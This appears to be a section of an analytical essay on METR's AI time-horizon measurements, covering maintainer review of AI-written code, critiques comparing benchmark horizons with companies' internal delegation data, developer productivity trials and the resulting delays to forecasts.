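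Only four of the reviewed solutions had passed the tests, so the result doesn't show that code that passes tests is almost never usable. If half of all passing solutions were ready to use, METR would still have a 6% chance of drawing four that weren't. The two projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards for documentation and formatting than many others. METR didn't tailor the scaffold to the work and thought better tools, or instructions with good examples from each project, might close some of the gap.

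METR suggested that the gap might help explain why AI slowed down experienced developers in its earlier productivity trial, which supplied the 18 issues. It also saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and other requirements that the tests didn't cover. AI's ability to meet those requirements might therefore be improving as quickly as its ability to write working code, while still lagging behind it, but a test of one model can't show whether this is so.

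### Would the maintainers accept it?

A larger study by METR (2026) covered five models and used SWE-bench Verified, whose automatic score is the share of bug fixes that pass a set of tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

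Reviewers don't always agree about whether code is good enough. In METR's earlier experiment on its own repository, different maintainers' scores for the same solutions had a correlation of about 0.9, but contractors' scores had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6. To measure this inconsistency in the larger study, METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

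METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate would be 50%. METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejections without having maintainers review them. As a check, the maintainers looked at failing changes for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one.

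The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

METR's confidence intervals don't include uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure comes from only 47 human-written changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%. A model with an unadjusted rate of 34% could then have an adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. The gap would remain throughout this range, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in its size.

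As a rough estimate, a 24-point drop from 62% to 38% on a success curve with METR's average slope corresponds to a time horizon about a third as long, or 11 months of progress if horizons double every seven months. With the flatter slope of 0.6, the horizon would be about a fifth as long. Both figures assume that success on SWE-bench Verified falls with task length as it does on METR's own tasks.

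The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. Newer models improved in ways that the automatic score did not measure. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

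Maintainers' acceptance rates rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If this difference is real, the tests increasingly overstate how much usable work models can do. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and among models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap seemed to narrow. METR considers the evidence for slower progress weak.

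The conditions differed from ordinary code review in ways that could have raised or lowered the acceptance rate. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its change after review, as a human developer usually does, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim that the models lack the necessary ability.

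This instruction is one reason the results look better than those from August 2025, when all four solutions that passed the automatic tests lacked adequate tests of their own. The changes were also far smaller, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines of code in the SWE-bench sample and more than 500 in the August study. The share of usable solutions among those that pass the tests may therefore fall as tasks get larger, which would matter for time horizons of many hours. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

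### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A program can test the central part of a bug fix, even when a maintainer has to review the fix, but much research work has no central part that a program can test. For example, it may take months to find out whether a decision about which experiment to run next was right, and people may never agree on whether it was the best choice.

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a program can't separate good attempts from bad ones as it can in coding or mathematics. In August 2025, METR raised the possibility that language models could judge the attempts instead. If their judgements are good enough, companies can train models on subjective work in much the same way. Otherwise, progress in coding will be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

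For one of the judgement tasks in their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then graded. Designing evaluations is close to METR's own work, so the graders knew what a useful one looks like. But their grades depend on what METR needs, and another organisation might value different designs.

According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the summary also quotes METR describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks. A year earlier, the best description was "clearly below the bar".

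The two statements can both be true if a borderline design has some merit but isn't good enough for METR to use. They give different impressions of progress, though. A count of useful designs would stay at zero while models went from hopeless to nearly good enough, just as pass/fail scoring on METR's other tasks leaves out near misses. The ratings show that improvement but not its size, since nobody knows how the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" compares with the gap between "borderline above" and a design METR would adopt.

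In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task two months earlier, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release to assess whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). The evaluation included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments that already have ratings.

Existing ratings make a judgement task much easier to score, because a program can compare a model's ratings with them. But the ratings then become the standard of correctness, so a model that noticed a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for it. This is a minor problem while models are clearly worse than people, but it would make the task less informative if models caught up. Rating an argument is also easier than producing a good one, so even a model that matched people on this task might not be able to choose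 a research direction well.

Kinniment and colleagues conclude that models are improving on work that is hard to score as well as on tasks with automatic checks. They don't have a doubling time for the hard-to-score work, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends there to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

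## What the trend says about real work

Critics who doubt that METR's plot is good evidence about jobs tend to make two claims at once. The *level* claim is that a model with a ten-hour time horizon is far less useful at work than that figure suggests. The *growth* claim is that even the doubling time, which METR trusts more than any single horizon, doesn't show how fast AI is getting better at real jobs. The level claim can be true even if the growth claim is false. For example, if AI's horizon on ordinary work were always a thirtieth of its horizon on METR's tasks, it would be about five doublings behind but would still double at the same rate.

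### Witkin's case that test tasks are unlike jobs

In Transformer, Witkin argues that readers can learn almost nothing from the plot about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Witkin starts with the messier half of METR's suite, on which no model in the 2025 paper had a success rate above 30%. Witkin considers this half more realistic and thinks METR should have made the low success rate its main result, though it would never have had the same impact.

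This is a good argument about the level of AI time horizons but a weaker one about their growth, because success rates rose by about as many percentage points on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half.

Witkin's argument about growth relies on errors that affect some tasks more than others. Besides the human times, Witkin points to *contamination*, where the answers to test tasks end up in a model's training data. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite to HCAST's own ratings of contamination risk. Of those 35, eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions.

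Contamination would distort the trend if newer models had memorised more answers than older ones. If every model had memorised the same answers, it would raise all the horizons and leave the trend roughly intact. METR later recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, and most changed by only 5 to 10%, which is some evidence against a distorted trend. But METR removed 28 of 157 HCAST tasks (18%), and Witkin's categories are broader than that set, so the recalculation addresses only part of the objection.

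One reader replied under the article that the human times hardly matter, because people share the graph for its straight line on a logarithmic scale. Another recalled that some commentators had expected the exponential trend not to extend beyond software engineering, and thought METR's study of nine other benchmarks had probably proved them wrong. The study is a fair reply to critics who say the trend is limited to code, but it doesn't show whether the trend holds outside tests, because those benchmarks also have answers that a program can check.

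### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam tries to measure the gap directly. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because scoring has to be mechanical, and that the records AI companies now publish of their own staff's AI use show how much difference this makes. He compares the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with three figures from forecasts and extrapolations.

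| Horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated from the index for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two multiples gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

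The OpenAI data come from the company's reports on how its researchers use coding agents. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a sequel with the same main title in November. The sequel estimates how often agents finish researchers' delegated tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

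These tasks differ from METR's in nearly every respect. They are real work in a large codebase, chosen by the people who delegate them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands are based on estimates of human effort. An agent that needs one correction from a researcher counts as having failed to work alone, whereas METR writes its tasks so that none should be necessary. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated the success rate at 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

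For Google, Naam uses documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026. Google's separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) fits Naam's argument. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that people remain involved even though some components are becoming automated.

### Testing the 33-fold gap

Naam's main figures convert a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR horizon, and METR measured none of the long horizons in the comparison. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a ten-point error would change the result fourfold. The conversion also has to extrapolate beyond the models that METR had measured reliably.

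METR's November results suggest that the highest figure is much too high. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. On METR's earlier suite, the 50% horizon was typically five to ten times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, the best 80% horizon would be about 2.7 to 5.4 hours, whereas the index gives 26.7 hours for September. METR's new tasks are harder, which may explain some of the difference, but anyone who trusts its latest measurement has a reason to reject the extrapolation.

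Dividing 2.7 to 5.4 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes still gives a factor of 13.5 to 27. That is less than 33, but too large to treat a time horizon as the length of task a company can safely hand over.

Impossible requests could account for some of what is left, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work or a file that no longer exists. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with METR's average slope, the 94% horizon is only about a fifth as long as the 80% horizon. METR removes tasks it finds to be broken, so this affects its horizons much less. But real work includes impossible requests that someone has to notice.

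The index is also an imperfect proxy for usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, which publishes the index. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Is the gap getting wider?

Naam's second argument, which matters more for forecasts, is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's data would predict. If that reflects the real pace of progress, it supports the claim about growth.

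The calculation below is a rough check using the success rates for March and October. It places each time band at its geometric midpoint (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes) and fits METR's logistic curve to the two points for each month. The first version fits a separate slope for each month, as METR does for each model. The second uses the average slope for both months.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March | October | Growth |
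|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 50%, same slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4.1 times |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80%, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1 times |

The 50% horizon doubled every five months in one version and every three and a half months in the other. Both rates are faster than METR's long-run trend, and the faster one is close to the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured in November. The 80% horizon either barely moved or quadrupled, depending on the slope. Naam's finding of slow growth could therefore come largely from the 80% cutoff. METR's own estimates at that cutoff also depend heavily on the fitted curve.

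Two points per month are very little to fit a curve to, and both bands are far longer than the 80% horizons, so those rows are extrapolations. The tasks also changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Researchers who learn which requests will fail stop making them, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't improved. Growing trust lowers the rate by leading researchers to delegate harder tasks, and OpenAI's September report says that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks.

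So the OpenAI data are good evidence that horizons on METR's tasks overstate what agents can do alone in real research, but they are only weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly at real research than at METR's tasks.

### What Kwa disclaims and what he defends

Kwa concedes much of the level claim. In METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits, he writes that a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can delegate shorter tasks to the AI, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take more human labour to fix. Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

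The note even contains an argument for the growth claim that is arguably better than Witkin's. AI companies can train their models on any task that can be scored automatically, and they train on such tasks extensively. Kwa says it is hard for METR to write scorable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because they would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Progress on scorable tasks could outpace progress on other tasks for as long as companies keep putting more effort into this training.

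Kwa also admits a possible selection bias. Like most benchmark builders, METR's staff mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. They are unlikely to build a task that seems out of reach for a decade, so the suite may leave out the work on which AI is improving most slowly.

He is wary of very long horizons for a different reason. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so its data can't show whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could carry out a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with no feedback at all. Forecasts built on such horizons depend on assumptions that the data hardly constrain. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the rate at which successive doublings get easier or harder can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

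Kwa defends the paper's estimate of how fast AI is improving on software and research tasks. Because horizons span several orders of magnitude, even imprecise estimates can show that they doubled every six to seven months over the long run. Extending that trend gives a one-month horizon in 2030. He considers the doubling time and the 2030 date the most important numbers in the paper and thinks it estimated them well.

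The 2030 date now looks late. The time horizon would have to double 2.6 times to go from 27 hours to 167, which would happen by mid-2028 at seven months per doubling, or by about September 2027 at 3.6 months. But Kwa is defending a much narrower claim than many readers take from the plot, since he doesn't claim that the same doubling time holds for jobs in general.

### Developers with and without AI

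METR has also measured what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. In early 2025 its results seemed to conflict, because horizons were doubling every few months while experienced programmers got slower when they used AI. AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR researcher Joel Becker attributes the difference to what each study measures. The time-horizon study measures whether an agent can complete a task by itself, while the programmer study measures whether developers finish existing work sooner with an agent's help.

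The trial ran from February to June 2025. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial that August with newer tools. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported in its February update that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both are consistent with AI making no difference.

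METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

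METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task took.

METR's update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown, while a METR progress report covering the same months says the data suggest that recent models materially speed up work. The benefit seems likely to have grown, since the known biases mostly hide the benefits of AI, but the size of the change is unknown.

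### The same task with two models

One alternative METR listed in February was an experiment in which everyone does the same task. METR ran a pilot that autumn, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model.

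People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8-times speed-up. Participants didn't have to give up AI, which removes the main reason developers had for avoiding the earlier trial, and they couldn't choose a task that suited the tools.

Because the design compares two models, it can't show how much either helps compared with working unaided. It also counts only active human time, so it measures the speed-up in labour. The speed-up in calendar time could be different if an agent ran for hours while its user did nothing. Making a script faster is also close to ideal work for an agent, because timing the script shows at once whether a change has helped. The pilot is therefore evidence that newer models save people time on well-specified research work, but it doesn't show how much they help with a researcher's other work.

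### How a long horizon can bring a small speed-up

The time a person spends on instructions and checking explains much of the difference. Suppose a task takes a developer *t* minutes, giving it to an agent and reviewing the answer takes *c* minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the developer redoes failed tasks from scratch, the average time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

Using the agent saves time only if its success rate, *p*, is greater than *c*/*t*, where *c* is the time spent on instructions and checking and *t* is the time the person would need without the agent. Suppose a newcomer needs 60 minutes for a task, instructions and checking take 25 minutes, and the agent succeeds half the time. If the newcomer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average is 55 minutes, a small gain. A maintainer who knows the code might do the same task in 30 minutes.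 With the same agent and overhead, the maintainer would average 40 minutes, a third longer than without AI. The agent would need to succeed 83% of the time for the maintainer to break even.

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, but the people in its first trial knew their projects and could be many times faster. A model with an hour-long horizon could therefore fail half the time on jobs that a maintainer finishes in minutes. Maintainers also have stricter standards than automatic tests and would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass them, which adds to the overhead.

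The example also shows why productivity can lag behind capability. Using the agent loses the maintainer time until its success rate on the task reaches 83%, so measurements of time savings before then would show no benefit, even though the agent was improving throughout. A slowdown in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how fast the models were improving, although it is strong evidence about how useful they were then.

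Even an agent that never fails can speed up only the work it does. In a July 2026 analysis of researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) divided research into coding and everything else. Writing *s* for the share of time that coding took before AI, *g* for the speed-up in coding and *ε* for how easily more code can make up for less of the other work, the overall speed-up is

*U* = (*s* × *g*^(*ε* − 1) + 1 − *s*)^(1/(*ε* − 1))

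If coding took up half of the working time and becomes ten times faster, the overall speed-up *U* is 1.8 when code can't replace other work at all (*ε* = 0). In that case, *U* can never reach 2, however fast coding gets. *U* is 2.3 when *ε* is 0.5 and 5.5 when *ε* is 2. METR doesn't know which value of *ε* fits AI research, so it tests a range.

The share of the work that is well specified matters just as much. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks. A month earlier, by OpenAI's estimates, agents had finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. In September, OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined jobs that take a skilled researcher a few days. It also expected overall progress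 to grow more slowly than its measures of agent activity.

AI also changes which tasks people take on. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they choose now, and the gain in the value of their work. A researcher might spend two hours with an agent building a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is a tenfold speed-up on the new task, but if the chart is worth no more than three hours of ordinary work, the gain in value is at most 1.5 times.

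In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. By the median estimates of 349 technical workers, AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this gain, and its first trial had already shown that developers' own estimates can be unreliable.

### How much the gap would delay a forecast

A constant gap delays a forecast but does not invalidate it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so agents would reach any given horizon on real work 18 months later than forecast if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost three years later if they double every seven months.

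The delay grows if AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests. With a doubling time of four months on tests and eight months at work, the gap would double every eight months, and a 33-fold gap would exceed 260-fold in two years. Forecasts of AI that takes over whole jobs therefore depend much more on the claim about growth than on the claim about level.

Direct evidence on AI's progress at real work is thin and comes mostly from the AI companies. Besides OpenAI's success rates, The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, but Claude itself produced some of the ratings. Such a steep rise is hard to reconcile with the view that progress on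 tests doesn't carry over to work. It can't establish a doubling time, though, because a share of work can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit.

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. It found a near-doubling of pace, but on clearly defined tasks, as The Rundown AI notes. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about them.

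Evidence from less tidy work is mixed. The rate at which maintainers accepted AI-written code rose somewhat more slowly than automatic scores, though the difference could be due to chance. Mertens and colleagues collected ratings from workers in many occupations. Models improved steadily in these ratings, but task length affected the ratings so little that a doubling time was almost meaningless.

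METR could test this more directly by repeating its pilot with each new model, on several tasks, including some without automatic scoring. It could then compare the trend in the hours people needed to reach a fixed standard with the trend in the same models' time horizons. The comparison would show whether each doubling of the time horizon saves people a steady, growing or shrinking amount of work.
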